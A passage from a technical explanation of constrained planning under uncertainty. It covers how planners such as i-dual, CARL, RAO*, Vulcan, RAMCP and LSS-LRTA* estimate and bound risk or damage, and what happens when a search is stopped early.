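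The estimate stays 0 however many times the route repeats the action. If the route required it 100 times, the expected damage would be 20 and the estimate would still be 0. The planner counts the damage only as it expands the route. In the original case, the known total is 0.2 after one use of the action and 0.4 after two, and it exceeds the limit only after the third.

The result depends on how the user defines the cost. In Trevizan and colleagues' formulation, an action has the same cost whatever its outcome. If the user charges the average damage of 0.2 to the action, both versions in the relaxed problem cost 0.2, and the estimate for three uses is the correct 0.6. The user can remove some of the optimism this way without extra computation.

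A relaxed planner can still underestimate damage when actions may fail. Suppose a route needs three successful uses of an action, and each attempt does 0.2 units of expected damage. If each attempt succeeds only half the time and the agent has to repeat the action until it works, three successes take six attempts on average and do 1.2 units of expected damage. The relaxed planner assumes that every attempt succeeds, so it counts three attempts and estimates 0.6. With a damage limit of 1, it would keep a route that it should reject.

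Such estimates can be so weak that they are hardly worth computing. The i-dual experiments included an elevator-routing problem with limits on each passenger's waiting and travel times. Replacing one common constraint estimate with zero helped slightly with two elevators and hurt slightly with one.

### Keeping the probabilities in the estimate

The 2017 paper introduced the first admissible estimates that account for outcome probabilities in stochastic shortest path problems. These estimates come from a smaller version of the linear program that i-dual uses to find policies, with some of the constraints left out.

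One of them starts from the relaxed problem with its separate outcomes and counts how often each outcome occurs. It then adds a rule that the counts for one action must be in proportion to their probabilities. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the counts of two outcomes with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rule is

$$p_1 Y_2 = p_2 Y_1.$$

In the damage example, the harmless outcome has a probability of 0.8 and the damaging one 0.2, so the planner must count four harmless outcomes for every damaging one. Three uses of the action give 2.4 harmless outcomes and 0.6 damaging ones, and counting one unit for each damaging outcome gives an estimate of 0.6. This exceeds the limit of 0.5, and the planner can now detect that before expanding any of the route.

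The other estimate uses projections. A state usually consists of several variables, such as the robot's position, its battery level and the parcel it is carrying. A projection keeps one variable and ignores the others, which leaves a small problem with its own flow of water. The planner sets up one flow for each variable. The expected number of times the agent takes each action must be the same in every flow, but the timing can differ. A real policy satisfies all these conditions, so the lowest-cost solution can't cost more than the best policy. This estimate is always at least as high as the one that counts outcomes, but computing it normally takes a larger linear program.

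Both estimates can also account for the limits, which helps when each estimate is exact on its own but the two are too optimistic together. For the delivery robot, a time estimate that accounts for the limit on average damage could rise from 9 minutes to 10, the true minimum.

The second planner in the 2017 paper, i²-dual, puts the conditions for these estimates directly into the main linear program. i-dual calculates an estimate for each frontier state before solving for a policy, while i²-dual's solver does both at once and can reuse the same conditions for many frontier states. i²-dual solved more problems than i-dual and expanded fewer states, whichever estimate i-dual used. Schmalz and Trevizan later found that i²-dual's estimates work best when the limits are tight and rule out less of the search space when the limits are looser.

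### Weights that change during the search

Schmalz and Trevizan's own planner, CARL, returns to the weighted sums of the last section, but it adjusts the weights as it goes. It gives each limited cost a weight $\lambda_i$ and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest value of

$$C_0(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big( C_i(\pi) - L_i \big),$$

where $C_0$ is the expected objective cost, $C_i$ the expected value of a limited cost and $L_i$ its limit. For fixed weights this is an ordinary problem without limits, so CARL can solve it with a fast search algorithm. For a feasible policy, the terms in brackets are zero or negative. The minimum over all policies is therefore never higher than the objective cost of the best feasible one. CARL tries to find the weights that make this lower bound as high as possible.

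All the weights start at zero, so CARL's first subproblem ignores the limits. Its solution is the quickest policy, however dangerous. CARL then compares the expected value of each limited cost with its limit. The gap shows how fast the lower bound would change with that weight. Raising the weight raises the bound if the cost is over its limit; if it is under, CARL lowers the weight, though never below zero.

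Routes A, B and C from the last section take 4, 7 and 6.5 units of time, with hazards of 5, 2 and 3. The hazard limit of 3 now applies to the average over runs. When the weight $\lambda$ is zero, CARL chooses A, whose hazard is 2 above the limit. When the weight is very high, it chooses B, whose hazard is 1 below the limit. The weighted cost of A is $4 + 2\lambda$ and that of B is $7 - \lambda$. These are equal at a weight of 1, where both are 6, the highest value the lower bound can take. CARL then combines the tied policies, taking A on a third of the runs and B on the rest, which gives an average hazard of 3 and an average time of 6.

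In the last section, no fixed weight could select route C, although it was the best feasible plan. This doesn't matter if the limit applies to the average hazard, because the mixture of A and B is quicker on average than C. But the mixture exposes the agent to a hazard of 5 in one run out of three, while route C never exceeds 3.

When CARL has several weights to adjust, it normally changes one at a time, which can fail. Schmalz and Trevizan give an example with two limited costs, each with a limit of 1. One action has an objective cost of 10 and uses 1 unit of each limited cost. The other two actions have an objective cost of 1, but each uses 11 units of one limited cost and none of the other. If CARL raises only one weight, the planner avoids the penalty by switching to the action that uses none of that cost, and the lower bound falls. The search would therefore stay at zero weights, where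 the limits have no effect. CARL can detect such failures by comparing the cost of the policy it extracts with the lower bound. It then switches to a slower method that changes all the weights together.

Better estimates of the hazard wouldn't stop CARL from exploring route A first, because hazard has no weight in the first subproblem. The estimates matter in later subproblems, where they have to be admissible for the weighted sum of all the costs. Schmalz and Trevizan report that CARL solved about 50% more problems overall than earlier planners, but did badly on some problems with tight limits because its estimates didn't account for those limits.

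### What an expected limit allows

Both i-dual and CARL may return a mixture of policies, and sometimes every policy in the mixture is infeasible on its own. Schmalz and Trevizan describe a commuter who wants to reach work quickly with limits on expected price and effort. Always running takes too much effort, and always taking a taxi costs too much. The best policy chooses between them with equal probability, which meets both limits exactly.

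The effect is more worrying for a safety limit. In the earlier example, a state's two continuations each broke a limit of 3 units, one with 4 units of hazard and the other with 4 units of noise. If the limits apply to the average, the agent can toss a coin to choose between them. The expected hazard and expected noise are then 2 units each, so the policy is feasible, but every run exceeds 3 units of one or the other.

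A limit on expected damage partly restricts single runs. If damage can't be negative and averages at most 4 units, the chance of 40 units or more is at most one in ten. A user who cares about rare disasters will usually want a stronger guarantee, and limiting the probability of failure directly is often more natural.

A limit on the probability of failure can be written as a limit on expected cost. If entering a forbidden state costs 1 and ends the run, and everything else costs 0, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, so a planner like i-dual can handle the limit. But i-dual assumes that the agent always knows its state, and it may return a policy that chooses at random. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, give several reasons to prefer policies without random choices. They are easier for people to interpret and repeat, and random choices are hard to carry out reliably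 when several agents have to coordinate. However, finding the best policy without random choices is NP-complete, whereas finding the best policy with them takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

### Execution risk

RAO*, the planner by Santana and colleagues, returns deterministic policies and can plan when the state is hidden. It needs the execution risk, or chance of failure, at each belief.

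Let $r(b)$ be the probability, according to belief $b$, that the agent is in a forbidden state already. If it isn't, it takes the action that the policy $\pi$ gives, makes an observation $o$ and forms a new belief $b_o$. The execution risk is therefore

$$er(b,\pi) = r(b) + \big(1 - r(b)\big) \sum_o p_o\; er(b_o,\pi),$$

where $p_o$ is the probability of observing $o$ given that the agent was safe before it acted. At the end of the plan only $r(b)$ remains, so the planner can start there and work backwards. The new belief $b_o$ also follows only the possibilities in which the agent was safe before it acted. The others have already counted as failures.

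The recursion weights the risk of each step by the probability that the agent has survived the earlier ones. For ten steps that each have a 10% chance of collision, it gives a total risk of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Simply adding the ten risks would overestimate the total at 100%, so a planner that did this could reject policies that are within the limit.

### How RAO* passes the limit down the tree

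RAO* builds a graph of beliefs in which each action links a belief to one possible next belief for each observation. The planner has to choose an action for each of these next beliefs because it can't control what the agent will observe. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses RAO* to plan a car's manoeuvres, guiding the search with value estimates and pruning it with risk estimates.

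To apply the risk test deep in the graph, RAO* has to work out how much of the original limit each branch can use. If the limit at belief $b$ is $\Delta$, rearranging the recursion shows that the risk after observation $o$ may be at most

$$\Delta_o = \frac{1}{p_o}\left[ \frac{\Delta - r(b)}{1 - r(b)} - \sum_{o' \ne o} p_{o'}\, er(b_{o'},\pi) \right].$$

The sum is the share of the limit that the other branches use. Their true risk is not yet known, so the planner uses an admissible estimate, which never exceeds the true risk. The allowance $\Delta_o$ is therefore never too small. RAO* prunes an action if a lower bound on its risk exceeds the allowance, so it never discards part of a feasible policy.

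For example, a rover may enter a canyon if its total chance of failure stays within 10%. It is safe at the entrance. Inside, it will find firm ground with a probability of 0.8 and loose ground with a probability of 0.2. On firm ground it can drive fast, steadily or slowly, with failure risks of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. On loose ground it can push on, with a risk of 0.40, or back out, with a risk of 0.30. The total risk depends on both choices:

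| Choice on firm ground | Push on over loose ground | Back out of loose ground |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.144 | 0.124 |
| Steady | 0.112 | 0.092 |
| Slow | 0.096 | 0.076 |

Only three of the six policies are within the limit, and none of them includes driving fast. Suppose the planner hasn't explored the loose ground and estimates its risk as zero. The allowance on firm ground is then $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, so driving fast passes the test. If the planner instead has a lower bound of 0.30 on the risk on loose ground, that branch uses up 0.06 of the limit. The allowance on firm ground falls to $0.04/0.8 = 0.05$, and RAO* prunes the fast option.

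Without uncertainty, a low estimate for a state affected the test only on plans that passed through that state. When outcomes are uncertain, a low estimate for the loose ground makes the planner keep a dangerous choice on firm ground, even though the estimates there may be perfect.

Each time the planner expands more beliefs, it recalculates value and risk from the new beliefs back to the start and selects the best policy that appears to meet the limit. It stops when that policy contains no unexplored belief, at which point the policy's risk is fully known. According to *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), one of the estimates Santana and colleagues suggest sets the risk of an unexplored branch to zero, which becomes a problem if the search stops early.

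Santana and colleagues tested RAO* on restoring power after a fault in an electricity network and on planning the work of autonomous science agents. It was useful for both, and its risk estimate let it quickly detect and prune overly risky branches. Ayton and Williams agree that RAO* finds the best policies quickly, even for very large problems, if its estimates are good. They add that good estimates can be hard to develop for a poorly understood environment. In the worst case, RAO* has to recompute its policy every time it adds new states, and it may go through every possible policy.

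### Why a branch that passes can still break the limit

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, criticise the pruning rule in RAO* because it tests a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for feasibility. The rule removes only actions that can't belong to a feasible policy, but it may keep some that break the limit. The planner therefore has to check the remaining actions, which complicates the algorithm and adds computation.

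Better estimates don't solve this. Suppose the rover's planner has the exact minimum risk on each kind of ground, 0.02 on firm ground and 0.30 on loose ground. The allowances are then 0.05 and 0.42. Driving steadily on firm ground has a risk of 0.04 and pushing on over loose ground has a risk of 0.40, so both pass, but their combined risk is 0.112, which is over the limit. Each allowance assumes that the rover will make its safest choice on the other kind of ground, so a policy that uses nearly all of both allowances uses the same slack twice.

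Zhitnikov and Indelman also object that a limit on the total chance of failure averages over everything the agent might observe, much as the damage limit did in Ho and colleagues' tunnel example. Here, a plan to drive slowly on firm ground and push on over loose ground meets the 10% limit, even though it has a 40% chance of failure on loose ground.

They propose a different limit with two settings. The first, $\delta$, is the minimum probability of being safe that the agent must have at each belief along the way. The second, $\epsilon$, is the largest acceptable chance that the agent's observations lead it through a series of beliefs that breaks this rule. If $\delta$ is 0.9, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the rover gets no further readings after it has identified the ground, the planner would reject the canyon altogether. The rover has a 20% chance of finding loose ground, which exceeds $\epsilon$,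 and even the safer choice there leaves it only 70% likely to be safe, which is below $\delta$.

With this kind of limit, Zhitnikov and Indelman derive a pruning test that is both necessary and sufficient, so the planner doesn't need a final check. In their simulations, the method was much faster than the baseline and avoided collisions equally well. However, it solves a different problem from RAO*, so a user who wants to limit the overall chance of failure still needs the final check.

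### Vulcan and limits that depend on the reward

Ayton and Williams keep the limit on the overall chance of failure but let it vary with the mission's expected reward. They imagine a vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. With a low fixed limit, the vehicle would stay away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples were next to them, while with a high one it would take large risks for slightly better samples. Their planner, Vulcan, uses a risk-bounding function, which gives the largest acceptable probability of failure for each level of expected reward. The function never falls as the reward increases, but it rises more and more slowly. For example, it might allow a 2% risk for 10 units of reward and 3% for 20.

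Vulcan also avoids the problem of branches drawing on the same allowance, because it tests each possible history of states and actions separately. If every history a policy can produce passes the test, the policy is certain to meet the limit, and the planner can check each branch without information about the others.

A much simpler test of this kind would give the rover a fixed risk allowance on each kind of ground, say 0.04 on firm ground and 0.34 on loose ground. A policy that used both allowances in full would have a total risk of exactly 0.1, so any combination of choices within them is feasible. These allowances rule out both driving fast and pushing on. They therefore exclude the policy that drives slowly and pushes on, even though its total risk of 0.096 is acceptable. If that policy had the highest reward, the planner would miss the best policy.

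Vulcan's test has the same weakness. It is sufficient but not necessary, so Vulcan may delete choices that could have been part of a feasible policy. RAO*, by contrast, keeps some choices that can't be combined within the limit.

Like the other planners, Vulcan begins by optimistically assuming that every history without a failure will pass. It explores histories by random sampling and tests each one when it reaches the planned number of steps. If a history fails, Vulcan deletes the action that led to it and continues. It also deletes any action that leads to a state with no actions left. Vulcan needs no estimate of risk or reward to guide it, which is useful in an environment like Europa's oceans, where nobody could supply a good one.

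On problems small enough for Ayton and Williams to compute the best policy, Vulcan's policies were on average a few percent worse. Vulcan ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore the whole state space, and on large problems it ran more than 10 times faster than heuristic forward search. It took 3 minutes to find a policy for a problem with about 35 trillion states.

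## Stopping the search early

RAO* and i-dual guarantee a feasible policy only once they finish, but a robot may have to act before then. A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any moment and get its best answer so far. Such an algorithm can guarantee that the answer's objective cost is close to the minimum or that the answer is feasible, and either guarantee can hold without the other. Optimistic estimates make the cost guarantee possible but undermine the feasibility guarantee while the policy is incomplete.

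### Bounding the cost of an early answer

Hansen and Zhou (2011), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, start from weighted A*, a variant of A* that deliberately inflates an admissible estimate. It multiplies $h$ by a weight $w > 1$ and expands states in order of

$$f'(n) = g(n) + w\,h(n).$$

States close to the goal have little remaining cost to inflate, so they look more attractive and the search reaches a goal sooner. The plan it finds may not be the cheapest, but it costs at most $w$ times the minimum, $C^*$. As in the proof for A*, some frontier state $n$ lies on a cheapest plan and has an exact $g(n)$, so

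$$f'(n) = g(n) + w\,h(n) \le w\,\big(g(n) + h(n)\big) \le w\,C^*.$$

A goal that the search has reached at a cost above $wC^*$ has a higher $f'$ than $n$, so the search expands $n$ first.

Weighted A* stops at its first plan. Hansen and Zhou's anytime version keeps searching and records every better plan it generates. It uses the inflated estimate to order the search, but drops any state whose ordinary $f$, computed with the admissible estimate, is not below the cost of the best plan so far.

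The admissible estimate also bounds how far the current plan's cost is from the minimum. Let $C$ be the plan's cost and $f_{\min}$ the lowest ordinary $f$ on the frontier. Any cheaper plan must cost at least $f_{\min}$, so $C$ is at most $C/f_{\min}$ times the minimum. As the search continues, $C$ falls and $f_{\min}$ rises. When no state on the frontier has an $f$ below $C$, the current plan is optimal.

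With a weight of 2, $f'$ is $2 + 2 \times 4 = 10$ for the delivery robot's aisle and $4 + 2 \times 5 = 14$ for its yard. The planner expands the aisle and immediately finds an 11-minute plan. The yard's ordinary $f$ is 9, so this plan is at most 2 minutes, or 22%, longer than the best one, which is a much tighter bound than the weight's factor of 2. One more expansion gives the 9-minute plan through the yard.

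Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, in *ARA* (2003), instead run a series of searches, each with a smaller weight, until the weight reaches 1. Their algorithm, ARA*, saves time by reusing every route cost from the previous search that is still correct. It expands each state at most once per search. If it later finds a lower-cost route to that state, it sets the state aside until the next search. After each search, the plan costs at most the current weight times the minimum cost. ARA* also calculates $C/f_{\min}$ and reports the tighter bound.

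In a small grid example, ARA* expanded only one more cell when it lowered the weight from 2.5 to 1.5, while a fresh search with a weight of 1.5 expanded 15. ARA* reached the optimal path after 23 expansions, 3 more than an ordinary A* search needed. Likhachev and colleagues also planned movements for a simulated robot arm with six joints, a problem with over 3 billion states. With a weight of 3, ARA* found its first plan in about 0.05 seconds, while a search for the optimal plan ran out of memory. In a simpler setting where both could finish, A* took 5.3 minutes and ARA* took 5.5.

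The bound can be loose on harder problems. After 90 seconds of planning for an arm with 20 joints, ARA* could guarantee only that its plan cost at most 14.9 times the minimum.

### Why the cost bound doesn't cover safety

None of these bounds includes a constraint cost. The delivery robot's 11-minute plan does 2 units of damage and its 9-minute plan does 6, and the limit is 4. An anytime search that considers only time therefore starts with a feasible plan and replaces it with an infeasible one, which counts as an improvement because it is provably the quickest.

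When each action has one known result, the planner can easily fix this by adding up the damage of each complete plan before recording it and rejecting those over the limit. It then keeps the 11-minute plan, and any plan it has recorded is feasible whenever the user stops the search. The bound on time still holds, because an admissible estimate can't exceed the time of the best feasible plan.

Inflating the damage estimate in the pruning test as well would be a mistake, because an overestimate there can rule out the only feasible route. Even when it doesn't, a plan that exceeds the damage limit by a factor of at most $w$ still violates the limit.

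### A reported risk of 1/4 and a true risk of 3/4

When outcomes are uncertain, the planner may have to stop with a policy it has only partly explored, so checking complete plans is no longer enough. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, by Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, gives a small example of how RAO* can go wrong.

The agent starts in state $s$ and moves to $t$ or $u$ with equal probability, whatever it does. From $u$ it always moves to $y$, which is forbidden. In $t$ it can choose action $a$ or $b$. Action $a$ leads to $v$, which is allowed and gives a reward of 10. Action $b$ leads with equal probability to $w$, which is allowed and gives a reward of 10,000, or to $x$, which is forbidden. The probability of reaching a forbidden state must not exceed 2/3.

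Suppose RAO* has explored everything except $u$ and what follows it when time runs out. Its estimate of the risk from $u$ is 0, which is admissible but wrong, since the true risk is 1. The planner compares the two actions as follows:

| Action in $t$ | Risk through $t$ | Estimated risk through $u$ | Reported risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $b$ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

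Both actions appear to be within the limit, so RAO* picks $b$ for its much higher reward. Its estimate of the risk is 1/4, but the policy fails with probability 3/4. The feasible action, $a$, was already in the explored part of the graph.

RAO* would have found the mistake if it had expanded $u$. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the heuristic determines the order of exploration, so in general the search is not guaranteed to reach $u$ in time. As with the rover's loose ground, a low estimate on one branch makes a dangerous choice on another look acceptable.

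### The same gap in i-dual

It follows from i-dual's linear program that its unfinished policies have the same weakness. This is an inference from how the program counts costs, not an experimental result. The reported constraint cost of an unfinished policy still includes an estimate for each frontier state. Let $q_n$ be the probability that the policy reaches frontier state $n$, $h_c(n)$ the estimated constraint cost from there, and $v_c(n)$ the true expected constraint cost of whatever the agent does after reaching it. Then

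$$\text{true cost} - \text{reported cost} = \sum_n q_n \big( v_c(n) - h_c(n) \big).$$

If the estimates are admissible, no term in this sum is negative, so an unfinished policy is never safer than it appears. In the example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent reaches $u$ with probability 1/2 and the estimate there is too low by 1, which accounts for the whole difference between 1/4 and 3/4.

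In the delivery robot example, i-dual's first policy sent the robot through the yard on every run. If the user had stopped the search then, the average damage would have been 6, which is 50% above the limit.

The formula also shows when an early stop is fairly harmless. If the policy reaches the frontier on only 1% of runs, the reported probability of failure can be too low by at most 0.01. The error in an average damage cost has no such limit, because the damage beyond the frontier might be very large.

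### Starting from the worst case: RAMCP

Chatterjee and colleagues fix the problem with a planner, RAMCP, that instead assumes every unexplored path ends in failure. Its upper bound on the risk starts at 1 and falls only when the planner finds paths that succeed.

RAMCP treats a run as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold, where later rewards count for less. The user sets this threshold and the largest acceptable probability of failure. The planner is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores by simulating many runs and builds a tree of the histories it has seen. In each simulated run, it chooses the action with the highest value of

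$$V_a + K \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_a}},$$

where $V_a$ is the average reward after action $a$ so far, $N$ is the number of visits to this point in the tree, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ there, and $K$ sets the amount of exploration. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried. This rule is optimistic about reward, but it only decides which runs RAMCP simulates.

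To bound risk, RAMCP keeps a second tree containing only histories that reach the end of the plan with enough reward. It calculates the exact probabilities in this tree instead of estimating them from the simulations, so a lucky series of samples can't make the bound too low. When simulation time runs out, RAMCP solves a linear program over the second tree to find the action probabilities with the highest expected reward within the risk limit. It then acts and repeats the process.

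In the example, a simulated run through $t$ and $a$ to $v$ is a success. Once RAMCP has found it, the risk through $t$ can be as low as 0. The risk through $u$ still counts as 1, so the bound at the start falls from 1 to 1/2, which is already within the limit of 2/3. If another run reaches $w$ through $b$, RAMCP can also consider mixing the two actions. Taking $b$ in $t$ with probability $q$ gives a risk of at most

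$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{q}{4},$$

so $q$ can be as high as 2/3. RAMCP reaches this answer without exploring $u$ at all. It also collects much of the large reward, which a deterministic policy would have to give up entirely. Chatterjee and colleagues note that deterministic policies can be arbitrarily worse than random ones in such problems.

The paper's anytime theorem covers the run from the first search onwards. If the bound at the start has fallen to $u$ when that search stops, the probability that the run ends below the reward threshold is at most the larger of $u$ and the user's limit. If $u is above the limit, the user still knows that this probability is at most $u$, and RAMCP can report that it cannot guarantee the requested limit.

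This caution also makes RAMCP treat safe regions as dangerous until it has explored them. If $u$ had led somewhere harmless, the agent could have taken $b$ every time at a true risk of 1/4, but RAMCP would have let it take $b$ only two thirds of the time until the search found that $u$ was harmless.

The bound may also fall slowly, because each successful path lowers it only by that path's probability. If a policy runs for 20 steps and each step has two equally likely observations, there are about a million possible histories, and RAMCP would need to find about 940,000 successful ones to prove a risk of at most 10%. Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on classical planning problems with hidden states, but the theorem is most useful where a few likely paths account for most of the probability.

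### Deleting dangerous actions as the tree grows

In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) use Monte Carlo tree search for robots whose positions, movements and sensor readings vary continuously. They set $\epsilon$ to zero, which gives the strictest version of the limit they proposed in 2022. The agent's probability of being safe must be at least $\delta$ at every belief it may reach.

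This limit is easy to check during the search because a single belief can violate it. Whenever a simulated run adds a belief to the tree, the planner calculates the probability of being safe there. If that probability is below $\delta$, the planner deletes the action that led to the belief, along with everything after it. It also removes the deleted runs' rewards from the averages further up the tree. Whenever the search stops, every action left in the tree has passed all the checks made so far.

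Zhitnikov and Indelman describe this guarantee as safety with respect to the tree expanded so far, which contains only the observations the search has sampled. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and an action leads to one of two observations. The likely one has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the agent 99% safe, while the other leaves it only 60% safe. The action should be deleted, but it stays in the tree until the search samples the unlikely observation. Ten independent samples have a 35% chance of missing that observation.

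Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore add a check on the propagated belief, which is the agent's belief after it acts but before it observes anything. The probability of being safe at this point is the average of the probabilities after each possible observation, including those the search hasn't sampled. If the average is below $\delta$, at least one observation must lead to a probability below $\delta$, so the planner can delete the action. The check doesn't catch every unsafe action. In the example, the average is about 95%, so the action passes.

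The extra check made a large difference in a task where a robot had to push a puck into a goal area while keeping both itself and the puck away from the edge. The planner simulated 1,500 runs before each move, and the results come from 20 trials per setting:

| Required safety, $\delta$ | Check on propagated beliefs | Trials without a collision | Trials in which the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
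| 0.7 | No | 30% | 90% |
| 0.7 | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | No | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 0% |

The third row shows most clearly what the guarantee leaves out. The planner kept an action only if every belief it had sampled after that action was completely safe, yet the robot had a collision in 80% of trials because the tree covered too few of the possible outcomes. With the extra check there were no collisions, but the puck never reached the goal.

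Even a complete tree would not limit the risk of a whole run, because $\delta$ applies to one belief at a time. In another task, a robot had to map an obstacle while working out its own position. With $\delta$ set to 0.8, it collided in 18 of 50 trials. Setting $\delta$ to 0.8 therefore does not ensure that the chance of collision per run is at most 20%.

Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that, as search time grows, a version of the planner converges to the best policy that meets the limit, and that the probability of a large error shrinks exponentially. The proof requires the robot's movement errors to be bounded. If the model gave every move a tiny chance of ending inside an obstacle, a long enough search would sample a collision for every action and might delete all of the actions.

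### Limits that hold only after convergence

Other sampling planners allow unsafe actions into the search tree but penalize them. The best-known example is CC-POMCP, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018. Like CARL, it turns the limit on expected cost into a penalty with an adjustable weight. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that such planners are guaranteed to meet the limit only once the search has converged, which in theory takes infinitely long.

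Stopping the search early is risky because the weight may still be too low, as it was when CARL first chose route A. A sampling planner estimates the hazard from a limited number of runs, so the weight may also adjust to the wrong value.

Zhitnikov and Indelman compared their planner with CPFT-DPW, which extends the approach of CC-POMCP to continuous problems. In one test, an agent had to move along a line to a small target interval between a cliff and a pit. Both planners had only 15 simulated runs before each decision. The agent using CPFT-DPW collided in 16 of 70 trials, and the one using their planner never did. However, the safer agent's average reward was lower, at −115 against −76, although the paper's abstract says that the new method also constantly finds better actions for the objective.

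With more simulated runs, the penalty method, CPFT-DPW, was too cautious instead. A robotic vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit without crossing a forbidden area, and both planners could simulate 1,000 runs per decision. Neither had a collision in 70 trials, but CPFT-DPW kept the robot as far as possible from the forbidden area and never got it to the exit.

Zhitnikov and Indelman blame the way the tree averages its results. An action's value includes every later action the search tried, and near a hazard many of those are dangerous. The penalties for them lower the estimated value of the whole area, even if the robot would never choose those actions. Their planner removes dangerous actions from the average, and with it the robot usually reached the exit.

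Ho and colleagues' planner reapplies an expected limit at every belief. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, it meets the limit with respect to the current search tree at any time, even before the search converges. However, it needs upper and lower bounds on the reward, and its exploration method works only with discrete actions and observations.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses a simplified model to calculate upper and lower bounds on conditional value at risk, a measure of the average outcome in the worst cases. The method discards actions that the bounds show to be worse than another. The bounds hold with a stated probability, and in tests they reliably separated safe policies from dangerous ones. Two bounds suit an interrupted planner better than a single optimistic estimate because the gap between them shows how much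 is still uncertain.

### What to return when no plan is certified

If time runs out before the planner has certified any plan, it should first find out how bad its current answer could be. If the limit is on the probability of failure, it can do this with almost no extra computation by replacing the risk estimate at every frontier state with 1. In the example from Chatterjee and colleagues, this raises the reported risk of $b$ from 1/4 to 3/4 and that of $a$ from 0 to 1/2, and the planner can then certify $a$ without further search. If the limit is on damage, the planner needs a pessimistic estimate at each frontier state, because damage has no natural maximum.

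If the best-looking policy fails this test, the planner can still return it on the assumption that the optimistic estimates are right. This keeps the expected reward high, but the limit then has no effect on the unexplored part of the policy. Returning the policy is a poor choice when the limit is meant for safety, and a worse one if the planner reports the optimistic estimate as the risk.

A better fallback is the plan with the lowest upper bound on its constraint cost. When each action has one known result, this is the lightest plan from WC-A*'s first backward search. Among routes A, B and C, the lightest is B, which takes 7 units of time. Finishing the search would have given C, which takes 6.5. Under the average damage limit, the delivery robot would always take the aisle and need 11 minutes per trip instead of an average of 10. These delays are small, but a long detour around every possible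 hazard could add much more time.

If even the lowest upper bound is over the limit, the agent can refuse the task and stay where it is. Zhitnikov and Indelman recommend that the robot with the puck do this when no feasible solution exists, concluding that the goal is out of reach. Refusing forfeits the whole value of the task, and a longer search might have shown that the task was safe.

Staying still isn't always safe. In one mapping test, a version of the planner deleted every action, including staying in place, because the robot's belief included some positions inside obstacles and staying still did not remove them. A second version first discarded those positions, since a robot that is still working can't have collided yet, and could then certify staying still as safe. No such correction would make waiting safe for a car on a motorway or a drone with a low battery, so the designer has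 to check the default action against the limit like any other.

If waiting is safe, the agent can keep searching. The only drawback is delay, and RAMCP's bound cannot rise as the search explores more paths. If waiting is dangerous and every bound is over the limit, the agent has to take a risk the user hasn't approved. The lowest upper bound is then the most defensible basis for choosing an action. A policy with a bound of 0.12 against a limit of 0.10 may well be feasible, while a bound of 0.9 may mean only that the search has barely begun. The planner should therefore report the bound together with the share of runs that reach unexplored states, so that the operator can tell whether a high bound reflects a known danger or an unfinished search.

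## Acting before the plan is complete

If waiting is dangerous, the agent may have to act long before a search can finish. An anytime algorithm such as ARA* doesn't solve this problem, because nothing limits the time it needs to find its first plan. *Real-Time Planning for Robots* (Cserna, 2019) gives the example of a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't pause in the air while its planner works. In real-time search, the planner must choose each action within a fixed time, even if it hasn't found a route to the goal. It works on the next action while the agent carries out the current one.

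Even where waiting is harmless, acting early can save time. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans for 2 seconds and drives for 10 finishes sooner than one that plans for 10 and drives for 5. But the agent that acts early relies on estimates that the search hasn't yet checked. The delivery robot's planner corrected its low damage estimate for the yard before the robot moved, whereas a real-time agent might already have been in the yard by then.

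### How LSS-LRTA* chooses a move

Many real-time planners build on LSS-LRTA*, short for Local Search Space Learning Real-Time A*. Koenig and Sun (2009), in *Comparing Real-Time and Incremental Heuristic Search for Real-Time Situated Agents*, study it for agents such as characters in computer games. The algorithm repeats four steps until the agent reaches a goal:

1. It runs A* from the agent's current state and stops after a fixed number of expansions.
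2. It picks the frontier state with the lowest $f$.
3. It updates the estimate at every state it has expanded, working backwards from the frontier.
4. The agent moves to the chosen frontier state.

The update in the third step is

$$h(s) \leftarrow \min_n \big[\, c(s,n) + h(n) \,\big],$$

where $n$ ranges over the frontier states and $c(s,n)$ is the cost of the cheapest route from $s$ to $n$ in the explored area. If no route leads from $s$ to the frontier, $h(s)$ becomes infinite.

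Suppose a robot is at a junction $s$ and its planner can expand only one state per move. Corridors $a$ and $b$ are each 1 minute away, and the estimated times from them to the goal are 2 and 3 minutes. Their $f$ values are therefore 3 and 4, so the planner raises the estimate at $s$ from 2 to 3 and the robot enters $a$. The only exit leads back to $s$, so the planner raises the estimate at $a$ to $1 + 3 = 4$ and the robot returns. Now $f$ is 5 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, so the robot takes $b$. Without the updates, $a$ would still have the lower $f$ value, and the robot would go back and forth between $s$ and $a$ forever.

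LSS-LRTA* always reaches a goal if the state space is finite, the estimate is consistent, every action costs at least some fixed positive amount, and the agent can reach a goal from every state. To see why, suppose the agent went round a loop of total cost $C$ and no estimate changed. At each move, the estimate at the state the agent leaves would equal the cost of the move plus the estimate at the state it enters. Adding these equations around the loop gives $h(s) = C + h(s)$, which is impossible because $C$ is positive. Every loop therefore raises at least one estimate, and each increase has a minimum size. The estimates stay admissible, meaning they never exceed the true costs, so the agent can't loop forever.

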